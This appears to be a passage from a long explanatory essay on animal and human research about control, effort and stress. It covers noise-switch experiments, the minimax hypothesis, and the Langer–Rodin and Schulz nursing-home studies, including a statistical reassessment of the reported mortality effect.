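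This is surprising because animals usually avoid unnecessary effort. Eisenberger describes experiments in which rats choose the shorter of two runways, or the easier of two levers to press, when both lead to the same food. Contrafreeloading also has exceptions. When Delgado, Han and Bain offered domestic cats both an open tray of food and a food puzzle in 2021, the cats mostly ate from the tray.

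Other psychologists doubted that animals work for the sake of working. In *Experience with the reinforcer* (Carlson and Riccio, 1976), rats had a weaker preference for earned pellets if they had already eaten such pellets in their home cages, or had eaten free ones just before the test. Changing the flavour at the test also shifted their preference towards the free food. Carlson and Riccio proposed that during training, eating a pellet had always been the cue to press again. When a trained rat eats a free pellet of the same kind, the familiar taste may send it back to the lever out of habit.

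Such a habit could keep an animal working for food but could not get it to start. Osborne (1978), in *A note on the acquisition of responding for food*, defended the view that animals readily learn to work for food even when free food is present from the start. Welker and Weidenman had criticized Osborne's earlier review, saying that there was little evidence for this view and that the review had blurred the difference between learning a response and keeping it up. The difference matters because an animal that has always been given free food has no habit of working for it.

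Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus offered another explanation in 1997, that animals may work at a second source of food to find out what it offers in case the free supply runs out. Very hungry animals have less time to explore, which would explain why hunger tends to reduce contrafreeloading. On this view the work is useful as well as satisfying, but it is useful only if the free supply is unreliable.

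When animals do stop working, they may be able to start again at once. *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement* (Epstein and Skinner, 1980) describes hungry pigeons that pecked rapidly at a moving dot that appeared before food arrived. When the experimenters made the food independent of the dot, pecking fell almost to zero. They then stopped the food altogether, and every bird began pecking again, at nearly 200 pecks a minute. The pecks had never produced the food, so this did not test willingness to work, but it shows that a behaviour can disappear while food is free and return when the food stops. A well-fed animal that does nothing may have no reason to act, whereas the helpless dogs lay still even though jumping would have ended the shock.

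### Learned industriousness

Effort is normally unpleasant, but according to Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, it becomes less so when it repeatedly leads to a reward, just as any signal of food becomes attractive. Because different kinds of effort feel somewhat alike, someone who has been rewarded for working hard at one thing should then work harder at others. The theory also predicts that rewards for little effort make people and animals favour easy tasks.

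Eisenberger and colleagues tested this with rats in 1989. They first let each rat choose between pressing a stiff lever for two food pellets and a light lever for one. Some rats then earned pellets in a runway by making five round trips per pellet, and others by making one. Yoked rats got free pellets in the runway. When the choice between levers returned, only the rats that had made five trips per pellet chose the stiff lever more often than before, and they kept doing so through all 12 test sessions.

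The other groups showed no change. Free food had not made the yoked rats less willing to press the stiff lever. The rats that made one trip per pellet had not become more willing either, even though they had full control over their food. Having to work hard for a reward raised the rats' willingness to work, but having control without much effort did not.

Studies of people mostly agree. Eisenberger and colleagues let second- and third-grade schoolchildren choose between copying nonsense words for a larger sum of money and doing nothing for a smaller one. They then paid some of the children for demanding work on other tasks, and those children chose the copying more often afterwards. Children who were paid for easy work, or given no tasks, chose it about as often as before. In 2004, however, Cameron, Pierce and So found that people rewarded for an easy task later did worse at another task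 than people who had received no reward. Because the rewarded people had still earned their reward, this is better evidence about low standards than about gifts.

The same group worked with depressed patients on a psychiatric ward. Eisenberger observed that staff on such wards often give patients attention regardless of what they do, as in a greeting, or in return for very little, such as combing their hair. This might help to keep patients inactive. In the experiment, an attendant asked patients on eight to ten occasions to help with cleaning and maintenance, and thanked some after each task and others only after four or five. The patients who had done more for each thank-you later spent longer sorting cards for a psychologist than either the other helpers or patients who had received the usual care. Their advantage lasted through four sessions, although the amount of work they did declined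 over time. The experiment shows that asking more of these patients made them more active, but it did not test whether unearned attention on the ward had made them inactive.

### Growing up with control over good things

A few researchers have given young animals control over ordinary comforts for weeks or months. Joffe, Rawson and Mulick reported in 1973 that rats raised in cages where they controlled food, water and lighting were less fearful in an unfamiliar open space than yoked rats. *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat* (Vasiljkovich, 1971) reported a similar experiment with less consistent results. Of 24 newly weaned rats, half lived in cages where they could get food and water by pressing levers, and the rest were their yoked partners.

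The rats stayed in these cages for 20, 30, 40 or 50 days. After 20 and 50 days, the rats with control were less fearful in an open space than those without it. After 30 days the groups did not differ, and after 40 days the rats with control were more fearful. Vasiljkovich suggested that unfamiliar cages and building noise had disturbed the 30- and 40-day groups. That is possible, but chance could also have produced the pattern, since there were only six rats at each length of stay. Control made no difference to how well the rats solved maze problems, which is some evidence against a lasting effect on learning.

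The results in monkeys are clearer. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and early socioemotional development*, gave some infant rhesus monkeys levers and similar devices that delivered food, water and treats. These "master" monkeys were later less afraid of a mechanical toy robot and explored more than their yoked counterparts. But the researchers raised the 20 infants in five groups of four, and only two groups had control. Monkeys that grow up together can make one another bolder or more timid, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 20 monkeys raised separately.

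In *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006) gave 12 infant monkeys treats for 12 weeks. One group got treats for pressing a lever, and the other got them regardless of what they did. The two groups had similar baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, so unearned treats evidently did not keep the second group in a state of stress, at least by that measure.

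Yoked animals in these studies differed from their partners in more than control. Their devices never worked, so they may have tried and failed many times, and they could not predict the next treat. An animal that received regular meals in a cage without levers would have neither problem. The yoked monkeys' greater fear might therefore come partly from frustration or uncertainty. None of these studies compared them with animals that received the same treats on a predictable schedule.

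One study of human infants did separate control from predictability. In *Control warning signals and distress in infancy*, 66 one-year-olds encountered a potentially frightening stimulus. Control over it made boys less afraid and led both sexes to approach it more. A warning signal did not lead either sex to approach it more, and it made girls more afraid. A second study, of 120 infants, found that control did not reduce crying until the age of 12 months. These results concern fear more than the enjoyment of good things.

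Watson and Ramey's 1972 experiment comes closer to measuring enjoyment. Babies about eight weeks old spent ten minutes a day for two weeks lying under a mobile. For some, the mobile turned when they pressed their heads against the pillow, while for others it turned by itself or stayed still. The babies with control learned to press more often, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed at the mobile. This suggests that very young children enjoy making things happen, and that babies whose mobile turned by itself missed that pleasure, but not that they were unhappy.

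## Does control relieve stress if it is never used?

In nearly every experiment on control, the subjects who have it also use it, as did the babies who could turn their mobile and the dogs that could end their shocks. The benefit could therefore come from acting, from seeing the action work, or just from knowing that one could act. To separate these explanations, experimenters have to give people control that they don't use. The American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer did this in the late 1960s with loud noise and a switch.

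### The switch nobody pressed

To study the stress of city life, Glass and Singer overlaid recordings of two people speaking Spanish, one person speaking Armenian, a mimeograph, a desk calculator and a typewriter, so that listeners could not tell the sounds apart. They played the tape in bursts, at up to 108 decibels, during a 24-minute session.

They ran about two dozen experiments over five years and summarised them in the US EPA's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973). Their most reliable finding was that people got used to the noise. In the first half of a number-comparison test, people made an average of 3.3 errors with loud noise, 3.3 with soft noise and 2.8 in quiet, and errors fell in all three groups in the second half. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, jumped at the first bursts and then declined. Noise kept disrupting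 performance mainly when people did two tasks at once or had to watch something constantly, such as a row of dials.

After the noise stopped, people who had heard it were worse at finding errors when proofreading and gave up sooner on graphic puzzles that looked soluble but were not. Klein, Faraday and Quigley (2004), in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress*, point out that the aftermath of stress may therefore affect health in addition to the stress itself.

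Some participants had a switch that would end the noise. The experimenters asked them to leave it alone if they could, and nobody pressed it. The switch worked, unlike the dummy switches in some other experiments, so these participants had objective control. They heard the same noise as those without a switch but showed minimal aftereffects. They persisted appreciably longer on the insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes.

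People also gave up on the puzzles sooner after loud noise at unpredictable times than after equally loud noise at predictable times. They even tended to give up sooner after soft unpredictable noise than after loud predictable noise. Lowering the volume from 108 to 56 decibels reduced the aftereffects less than making the noise predictable or giving people the switch did.

Physiological arousal declined equally fast whether or not the noise was predictable, and only the aftereffects differed. By 1973 Glass and Singer attributed the aftereffects to accumulated exposure to the noise. The title of their 1969 paper with Lucy Friedman, *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor*, had suggested that they came from the effort of adapting to it. Glass and Singer's EPA summary does not compare people's arousal with and without the switch, so it cannot show whether the switch reduced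 arousal.

The persistence may also have a more mundane explanation. Participants who had a way out, and had agreed to a polite request not to take it, may have felt more cooperative towards the experimenter and so tried harder at a dull or impossible task.

### Does the body respond to an unused option?

Bodily measurements are less open to that objection, because people cannot easily relax their bodies to please an experimenter. *The effects of actual and potential stressor control* (Carr, 1985) reports such measurements from two experiments with brief bursts of loud noise. Participants who had control over the noise used it in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, a comparison group without control heard the same pattern of noise and had the same information about when it would come. The groups were also matched on age, sex, coping style and three personality traits.

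People with control showed less physiological stress while waiting for the noise, whether or not they used the control. The groups did not differ reliably in how stressed they said they felt, or on any measure during the noise. Carr also found that people who coped by distracting themselves reported less stress while waiting.

Control that people use seems to have wider effects. *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* exposed ten volunteers to 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control and once without. On the day without control, they felt more helpless, tense, anxious and depressed. They also had more electrical activity in the skin and more of the hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol. In the rat experiments, by contrast, control did not reduce the rise in stress hormones. The difference may be because noise is much milder than repeated shock, but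 ten people are too few to be sure.

In *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) compared different amounts of control over noise. Some people could start the noise, some could stop it and some could do both. The more control people had, the fewer errors they made during the noise on a task that needed attention to detail, and the longer they persisted at another task afterwards. The experiment is weaker evidence about unused control, since people who decide when a noise starts presumably have to start it at some point. But it shows that control can help during noise as well as after it, at least when the task is demanding.

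### Four explanations

The simplest explanation, that control makes events more predictable, does not seem to fit control that is never used. Someone who ends a noise knows when it will end, but an unused switch gives no information about when the next burst will come. Carr and Wilde (1988), in *Effects of actual and potential stressor control*, concluded that predictability could not explain the benefit, because people with control were calmer even when both groups had the same information. Klein and colleagues do note that predictability alone reduces aftereffects, and Richard Schulz found in 1976 that predictable visits did elderly people as much good as visits they controlled.

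A second explanation is that people and animals relax when they have a sign that they are safe for now. An animal that has just ended a shock knows it has a short rest before the next one, so its own response serves as a safety signal. Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and Suzanne Miller tested this in 1984 by giving yoked rats a signal at the end of each shock. These rats were no more afraid than the rats that ended the shocks themselves. Safety signals may therefore explain much of the benefit of using control, at least for fear in rats. They do not explain the benefit of an unused switch, because someone who never presses it does not produce the signal.

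Miller had already proposed a third explanation, the minimax hypothesis, in *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979). People with control believe they can rely on their own response for relief, so they know that future danger will stay below some limit. People without control may get the same relief but have no guarantee that it will continue.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a person fears that a noise could become as bad as *M* on a scale from 0 to 100. They would press the switch once it reached *T*, the most they are willing to bear, and pressing would cost them *c* in effort or embarrassment. The worst they have to fear is then

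worst case with a switch = the smaller of *M* and *T* + *c*

If *M* is 90, *T* is 60 and *c* is 5, the switch lowers the worst case from 90 to 65, even if the noise never goes above 40 and the person never touches the switch.

Carr's results only partly fit this hypothesis. *Controllability and Human Stress* found that existing evidence is fully consistent with it only if one also assumes that unpleasant events hurt less when a person is relaxed beforehand. Carr's participants were calmer while they waited, but the noise did not reliably affect them less once it came. This weakens the assumption but does not refute it, because real differences may have been too small to detect.

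A fourth possibility is that having a switch makes listeners see the noise as something they are choosing to put up with, rather than something other people are doing to them. Glass and Singer's own explanation was similar. They thought that people without a switch came to see themselves as helpless and so tried less hard afterwards. But helplessness can't be the only cause of aftereffects, because people also show them after an unusually demanding task with no uncontrollable noise.

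The minimax hypothesis alone doesn't easily explain Sherrod's results. Being able to stop the noise already limits how bad it can get, yet people who could also start it did even better. Perhaps starting the noise made it feel more like their own doing. They would also have known when to expect it, so predictability could also explain the extra benefit.

### An experiment that would separate them

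The explanations predict different results for people who already know the worst that can happen. Suppose everyone in an experiment hears the same noise with the same warnings, and half have a working switch that they do not press. The experimenter truthfully tells half of each group that the noise will never be louder or longer than a sample they have just heard and found bearable. The others learn nothing about how bad it could get.

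| Explanation | Does an unused switch help people who do not know the worst? | Does it help people who know the worst is bearable? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | No | No |
| Safety signals | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No, because there is nothing left to limit |
| Changed meaning | Yes | Yes, because they are still choosing to stay |

Supporters of the safety-signal explanation could reply that the switch is a signal that nothing terrible can happen. Their prediction would then be the same as the minimax hypothesis's.

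None of the noise experiments used this design. Glass and Singer's participants heard many similar bursts, so by the end of the session they probably knew roughly how bad the noise would get. If so, the minimax explanation implies that the switch mattered less and less, and the clear benefit on the puzzles afterwards would count slightly in favour of changed meaning. But the participants could not rule out something worse, and the relief they felt early on might have carried over to the puzzles. The evidence counts against predictability and safety signals as complete explanations, but it does not settle the choice between minimax and changed meaning.

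### When control adds to stress

Having control sometimes makes things worse. *Personal Control and Environmental Stress* (1986) identifies the effort required as an important factor in how control affects mind and body. The switch required no effort, whereas the "executive" monkeys had to keep pressing a lever. However, the way the experimenters selected those monkeys makes their ulcers hard to interpret.

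Jay Weiss, who had earlier found fewer ulcers in rats that had control, produced clearer evidence in 1971. In this experiment, the response that ended or prevented a shock also delivered a brief shock, and the rats with control developed more ulcers than their yoked partners. Weiss proposed that stress increases with the number of times an animal tries to cope, and decreases when each attempt clearly brings safety. His rats had to keep responding, and each response brought a shock before it brought relief.

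Control can also require constant attention. Someone who can avoid a shock only by responding to a faint warning has to keep listening for it, while someone with no control can think about something else. In Carr's experiments, people who thought about other things reported less stress. Control that prevents such distraction could therefore cause more stress than it relieves.

The effect of responsibility is harder to isolate. Jerry Burger argued in 1989 that people may dislike having control if they worry about how others will judge their use of it, or if they think it makes a good outcome less likely. Minimax likewise implies that control does not reassure someone who trusts their own response less than the alternative. In Habermann and Büchel's heat experiment, the hottest stimulus hurt slightly more when participants had chosen it than when a computer had. This may be because they had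 inflicted it on themselves, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### When an option stops comforting

An option can fail to reassure people if using it would do them too much harm, even if they never have to use it. In the calculation above, if the harm from pressing were 40 instead of 5, pressing at 60 would be as bad as enduring a noise of 100. Since the person fears nothing worse than 90, the switch would no longer improve the worst case. An employee who would lose their home by quitting an unbearable job has this kind of option. Participants in the noise experiments would have had to go against the experimenters' wishes to press, yet they still benefited from having the switch, which shows that a small drawback does not remove the benefit. None of those experiments varied the drawback to find the point at which the benefit disappears.

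People may also doubt an option they have never seen work. Someone who never presses a switch doesn't see what it does, so they have to rely on what others tell them or on experience with similar switches. The experimenter's word was evidently enough to convince participants during a 24-minute session in a university laboratory.

People can form different beliefs about how much control they have, even when they can test it repeatedly. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, participants received electric shocks together with bursts of white noise. After eight seconds, a shape appeared on the screen. Pressing the right arrow key within three-quarters of a second ended the trial; otherwise, the shocks and noise continued for another four seconds. Participants had to learn by trial and error which key went with which shape, and the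 experimenters gradually shortened the wait for the shape to six seconds to strengthen participants' sense of control. Participants' beliefs still developed along different paths, and these beliefs predicted their emotional reactions even after accounting for their actual control. People who were already upset may have judged their control more pessimistically, so the beliefs did not necessarily cause the reactions. Beliefs could diverge more when people never test their control.

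Such doubts might grow over time. Glass and Singer's longest-term evidence comes from children in New York high-rise flats, where noise ranged from about 55 decibels on the 32nd floor to 75 on the 8th. Children in noisier flats were worse at telling speech sounds apart (a correlation of about 0.45), and the link was stronger among those who had lived there longer. The study did not measure control, and the switch experiments lasted less than half an hour, so nobody knows whether an unused option would still help after years of noise.

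Finally, someone else may be able to disable the option. The experimenters could have disconnected the switch at any time, but participants had little reason to expect this. An experimenter could test whether such a possibility matters by giving another person a second switch that overrides the participant's. According to the minimax hypothesis, participants would then find their own switch reassuring only as far as they trusted the other person, who could stop them from limiting the noise. If that person secretly disconnected the switch, a participant who never pressed it would continue to feel reassured.

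## What happened when nursing-home residents gained control and then lost it?

The noise experiments lasted less than an hour, but people in nursing homes may live for years with staff deciding when they eat, wash and go to bed. In the 1970s two teams of psychologists gave elderly residents more say over part of their lives, then checked on them much later. One team found benefits that had apparently lasted 18 months, while the other found that the residents who had improved declined sharply after the experiment ended.

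### Two talks on two floors

The first experiment, reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976), took place in 1973 in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that giving them decisions to make might reverse some of the damage. The researchers chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The experiment covered 47 residents on the fourth floor and 44 on the second.

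The home's administrator called a meeting in the lounge of each floor. Residents on the fourth floor were told that many of them didn't realise how much influence they had over their own lives. The administrator said they should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and tell the staff if they wanted something changed. Each resident could choose a plant, which they would look after themselves, or decline one. The home would show a film on two nights the following week, and residents could choose which night to go, if they wanted to go at all.

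The administrator told residents on the second floor about much the same amenities but stressed that the staff were responsible for making residents happy. A nurse handed each resident a plant, and the staff watered the plants and decided who would see the film on which night.

Langer and Rodin took measurements a week before the talks and three weeks after them. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the results for a question about general happiness, which only 45 of the 91 residents answered. On an eight-point scale, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between these changes, about half a point, was statistically significant.

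The two floors differed far more in the nurses' ratings. The nurses judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents they rated had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. Fourth-floor residents also spent more time visiting others, and more of them went to the film. Ten of them entered the researchers' competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one resident from the second floor.

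According to the nurses, 71% of the second-floor residents had become more debilitated in those three weeks, although their routine had hardly changed. The administrator's promise that staff would take care of everything may have harmed them by making them feel more dependent, which would explain part of the gap between the floors. Langer and Rodin could not separate any such harm from the benefit of the other talk because they had no floor that heard neither.

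The fourth floor's treatment also combined several things, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Choosing a plant and a film night gave residents real control, though only over small matters. Much of the rest of the talk described freedoms they already had, so it could change their perceived control but not their objective control. Looking after a plant also gave them a duty.

### Did the talk save lives?

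Rodin and Langer returned to the nursing home 18 months later. Only 26 of the residents in their original comparisons were still living there, and the nurses again gave those from the fourth floor better ratings. But the study became famous for its findings about deaths. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) notes that nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States teaches it.

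| | Died within 18 months | Survived | Total | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor (own responsibility) | 7 | 40 | 47 | 14.9% |
| Second floor (staff's responsibility) | 13 | 31 | 44 | 29.5% |
| Both floors | 20 | 71 | 91 | 22.0% |

Twice as large a share of residents died on the second floor. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, suppose that everyone had the same 22% risk of dying. About ten deaths would then be expected on each floor, so the observed numbers are only about three deaths away from an even split. The usual test divides the gap between the two death rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

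z = (0.295 − 0.149) / √[0.220 × 0.780 × (1/47 + 1/44)] = 0.1465 / 0.0869 ≈ 1.69

If the floors had the same risk, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers, gives 13%.

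Rodin and Langer first reported a z of 3.14, which would mean that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 600 times. They published a correction in 1978. As Hall quotes it in *Hotels and houseplants*, they reduced the figure to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant". The psychologist Christopher Green gave the corrected figure as 1.74 in a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for psychology teachers.

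The small discrepancy probably comes from the version of the test and from rounding. Rodin and Langer used a version that first transforms each percentage with an arcsine function. It gives 1.70 with the exact counts and 1.73 with death rates rounded to 15% and 30%. By any of these figures, the result falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The correction attracted little attention. The trade magazine McKnight's reports that when the psychologist James Coyne checked, scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times.

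The study was too small to show either that the talk saved lives or, as Hall concludes, that it had no true effect on mortality. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points more deaths on the fourth floor to about 32 points fewer. If the talk had cut the death rate from 30% to 15%, a study of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant result.

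### What the critics and defenders say

Langer and Rodin randomly assigned the talks to floors, not to individual residents. This is a more basic problem because it affects every result, not just the deaths. Hall suggests that fitter people may have lived higher up, or that one floor may have had more sunshine or kinder staff. Langer and Rodin had chosen floors with similar residents and compared changes over time, so lasting differences between the floors are less of a worry. But a flu outbreak or the departure of a popular nurse could still have affected only one floor.

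The significance tests don't account for this problem because they treat the 91 residents as independent, although people on the same floor share nurses, infections and company. With only one floor for each talk, no calculation can separate the effect of the talk from the effects of whatever else happened on that floor. The talks were assigned at random between the two floors, so the floor that would have done better anyway had an even chance of getting the talk about responsibility.

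The staff may also have contributed. In the same 2014 discussion, McKelvie defended the study partly because the raters did not know which treatment the residents had received. That protects against deliberate favouritism, but the nurses may still have noticed differences, since only those on the second floor were watering everyone's plants. If fourth-floor nurses began to let residents do more for themselves, that would be part of what Langer and Rodin wanted to test, but if they simply became more cheerful, residents could have benefited without having any more control.

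Coyne raised another possibility, that a plant or pet could improve health by changing what people do each day. Dog owners walk more, for instance. This seems less likely to explain much here, because watering one houseplant involves very little exercise.

McKelvie also pointed out that the deaths were only a small part of the two papers, and found no serious errors in the rest. This is a fair response to the correction, which did not affect the earlier findings on happiness, alertness and activity, but it doesn't address the objection about floors. The fourth floor probably did become livelier within three weeks, since several different measures gave consistent results, but the reason is uncertain.

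### Visits that residents could control

Richard Schulz avoided the problem of floors by assigning individuals at random. In an experiment published in 1976, he divided 40 people in a retirement home into four groups of ten. University students visited three of the groups over about two months:

| Group | Who decided when visits happened? | Did residents know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The resident, who also chose how long they lasted | Yes |
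| Predictable | Somebody else | Yes, including how long the student would stay |
| Random | Somebody else | No, students dropped in unannounced |
| No visits | – | – |

Schulz yoked the predictable and random groups to the control group, so that all three received similar amounts of company.

By the end, residents who controlled their visits from students were healthier, more active and had more zest for life than those who had random visits or none. But residents who knew when a student would come, without controlling the visits, did just as well. Those with random visits did no better than those with none, so company alone did not explain the improvement. Schulz concluded that control had probably helped by making the visits predictable.

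This agrees with the heat experiment by Habermann and Büchel, in which knowing what was coming provided most of the relief from mild pain. However, the nursing-home experiment compared groups of only ten people, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of control over predictability only if that advantage was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile benefit.

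Notice of a visit also gives people some control. A resident who knows that a student is coming at three o'clock can get dressed, find some photographs and make sure she is awake. These preparations can improve the visit even though she can't change its time. A resident whose visitors arrive at random can't prepare. Schulz's result therefore suggests that people don't need to control when a pleasant event happens, but it doesn't show that they would benefit from predictable events they could do nothing about.

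Control might also matter more for events that people sometimes want to avoid. Most of Schulz's residents presumably welcomed visitors, so being able to refuse one mattered little. If the visitors had been tiresome, being able to send them away would have mattered more than knowing when they would come.

### After the students left

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment and reported in 1978 that the benefit had disappeared. The two groups that had improved, those with control and those with predictable visits, had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two had remained stable.

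Residents seem to have declined because they lost visits they could arrange or look forward to, the only kind that had helped them. A simpler explanation is that they missed their visitors, but the random group, whose visits were unannounced, lost just as much company and did not show the same decline.

The predictable group had never controlled its visits and declined too, so the results do not show that losing control is especially harmful. Reactance theory might predict a stronger response in the control group, because its members had lost a freedom. But each group had at most ten people, and some had probably died or moved away by then, so the follow-up was very unlikely to detect such a difference.

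Part of the decline may have been due to chance. In any small experiment, the groups that score highest at the end are likely to have been lucky as well as better treated, so their later scores would tend to fall even if ending the visits had done no harm. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, since Schulz and Hanusa described the declines as precipitous. The first follow-up came long after the last visit, so it is also unclear whether residents declined within weeks of that visit or much later for other reasons.

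### Why one benefit seemed to last

Rodin and Langer found benefits after 18 months, while Schulz and Hanusa found none after 24. One difference is that, after the psychologists left, the Connecticut residents could still arrange their rooms and decide how to spend their days, and many presumably still had their plants. Schulz's residents had controlled only the visits, and they lost that control when the experiment ended. Asking for a visit had made one much more likely during the experiment, but it made no difference afterwards.

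The other explanation is that the two studies left residents with different beliefs about themselves. The Connecticut administrator told residents that they were capable of running their own lives. Someone who believes this can apply it to new situations, and each small success gives them another reason to believe it. Schulz's residents had less reason to believe it, because they could credit their improvement to the students. In attributional terms, the talk encouraged residents to see the cause of their improvement as internal, stable and global, whereas the visits encouraged them to see it as external and temporary.

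Both explanations could be true. If lasting options matter most, a home could preserve the benefit by leaving its residents' choices in place. If self-belief matters most, residents might keep some of the benefit even after losing those choices. The two studies do not show which matters more, because the Connecticut residents had both the options and the encouragement, while Schulz's residents had neither once the visits stopped.

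Researchers could give all residents the same new choices for several months, but tell only half of them that the choices worked because of their own abilities. They would then have to withdraw the choices from some people in each half and see who declined. Few ethics committees would approve this now, partly because of what happened to Schulz's residents.

There may also be no lasting difference to explain. Rodin and Langer's follow-up had the same weakness as the original study, which compared one floor with another, and many of the original residents were no longer there, so it may have overstated how long the benefit lasted. Schulz and Hanusa's follow-up may have exaggerated the harm. Both studies fit the more modest conclusion that residents do better while they have some control or predictability, but that little is known about what effects remain afterwards.

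### The ethics of a temporary benefit

Schulz and Hanusa discussed the ethical problem alongside their results. A resident who felt better for two months and then worse for three years might have been better off without the visits. The original experiment had looked harmless because the students were only offering company to people who might have been lonely, but experimenters can't assume that a kind treatment does no harm if they will later withdraw it.

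Warning people at the start that visits will end would help them decide whether to take part. It might not help them much when the visits stop, because nobody knows in advance how much they will miss something. Researchers could instead reduce visits gradually, find volunteers to continue them, or choose a benefit that residents can keep.

*The effects of a control-enhancing intervention for nursing home residents* (2003) describes a small experiment in which researchers randomly offered ten residents the option of caring for a plant, while ten others received only their usual care. The researchers later offered plants to the second group too. Nobody had to lose anything to provide a comparison, but the experiment therefore could not test what happens when control ends.

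### Have later experiments confirmed the benefit?

The 2003 study found no clear evidence that the plant improved depression or life satisfaction more for some kinds of resident than for others. Residents' cognitive abilities and locus of control did affect how much the plant changed their confidence in managing their health. But only 17 people eventually received the treatment, so a few unusual residents could have produced that pattern.

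Another experiment came closer to repeating the Connecticut talks. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message about their responsibility and were given real opportunities to make choices. Another 14 heard about the home's commitment to looking after them. After allowing for earlier scores, the researchers found that the first group felt more competent and had higher self-esteem.

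These results suggest that such a talk can change how residents see themselves. But the outcomes measured were similar to what the talk told residents, and someone who has just heard that they are capable may say so on a questionnaire without being healthier or happier.

*Leisure, Perceptions of Control and Well-Being* tested choice without the encouraging message. Among 43 residents, some could choose whether to join a daily leisure programme, some could choose among four equally interesting activities, and some had both choices. It reports no significant differences in perceived health, wellbeing or satisfaction with leisure between residents who had choices and those who did not.

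One reason may be that choosing among equally interesting activities gives people little control over how much they enjoy themselves. The option to stay away should have been more valuable, at least to anyone who disliked the programme. Because the groups were small, the experiment does not rule out a benefit.

Greenhouse Grower, another trade magazine, describes a study by Claudia Collins and Angela O'Callaghan in which 18 assisted-living residents took a two-hour class on growing houseplants each week for four weeks. Residents chose which plants to take home and how to pot them, and the study reported positive effects. But they also spent those eight hours with instructors and other residents, which could have helped them even without the plants.

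Harvard Magazine describes work by Langer and colleagues at Yale in which elderly people remembered more when success earned them small gifts. Their memory also improved when researchers built personal relationships with them. The gifts gave people a reason to make an effort, but the effect of the relationships suggests that control over a reward was not the only way to motivate them.

### The argument in 2026

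Researchers still cite the nursing-home papers to support broader claims about the mind and health. Aungle, Chen and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Myopia*, cite both among the evidence that mindfulness, in Langer's sense, affects many health outcomes, but they do not mention the correction to the mortality result. Their paper mainly defends a later experiment in which bruises healed more when people believed more time had passed.

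Brown and Gelman (2026) reply in *This is the reason for external replication* that noisy experiments can't support such claims unless independent researchers repeat the experiments with plans registered in advance. They were not discussing the nursing-home study, but their point applies to it. There were only 20 deaths on the two floors, and a persuasive explanation of why control should prolong life cannot make up for so few.

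A proper replication would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 residents in each group if they assigned people individually. Expecting a short talk and a plant to halve deaths seems optimistic. To detect a fall from 30% to 25%, they would need about 1,250 in each group.

Assigning whole floors would increase these numbers, because people on the same floor tend to have similar outcomes. The multiplier is

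1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of residents on a floor and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. If each floor had 45 residents and ρ were only 0.02, the multiplier would be 1.88. Even the optimistic version would then need about 226 residents in each group, or five floors for each talk instead of one.

### Autonomy in aged care

Most newer research measures how much autonomy residents feel they have, instead of giving them more of it. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 reports published between 1994 and 2022. The review was based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they act willingly.

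Autonomy in this sense overlaps with perceived control but is not the same. A resident who is happy to let the kitchen choose her dinner may feel fully autonomous while having no control over the menu. Similarly, "being controlled" in this research means feeling pressured, ignored or frustrated, and doesn't simply mean that somebody else decides. The review found these average correlations:

| Outcome | Feeling autonomous | Feeling controlled |
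|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | 0.33 | −0.28 |
| Physical wellbeing | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Willingness to rely on staff | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| All outcomes together | 0.33 | −0.16 |

The figures for autonomy come from 18 studies and those for feeling controlled from eight. A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for this kind of research, though it means differences in autonomy account for only about 11% of the differences in wellbeing. The link was similar across countries and ages, and did not differ reliably between the three outcomes.

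These correlations can't show that autonomy causes wellbeing. A depressed resident may feel that nobody listens to her, and staff may give more freedom to healthier residents. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials. One reported less anxiety after an intervention to support autonomy and the other reported more physical activity, but their methods differed too much to combine the results.

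The results for feeling controlled came mainly from measures of frustrated psychological needs (−0.25) and lack of motivation (−0.27). Lack of motivation is also a common symptom of depression, so some of these studies may have partly measured the same thing twice. Acting because of outside pressure or reward, which seems closer to what people usually mean by being controlled, had almost no link with wellbeing (−0.04).

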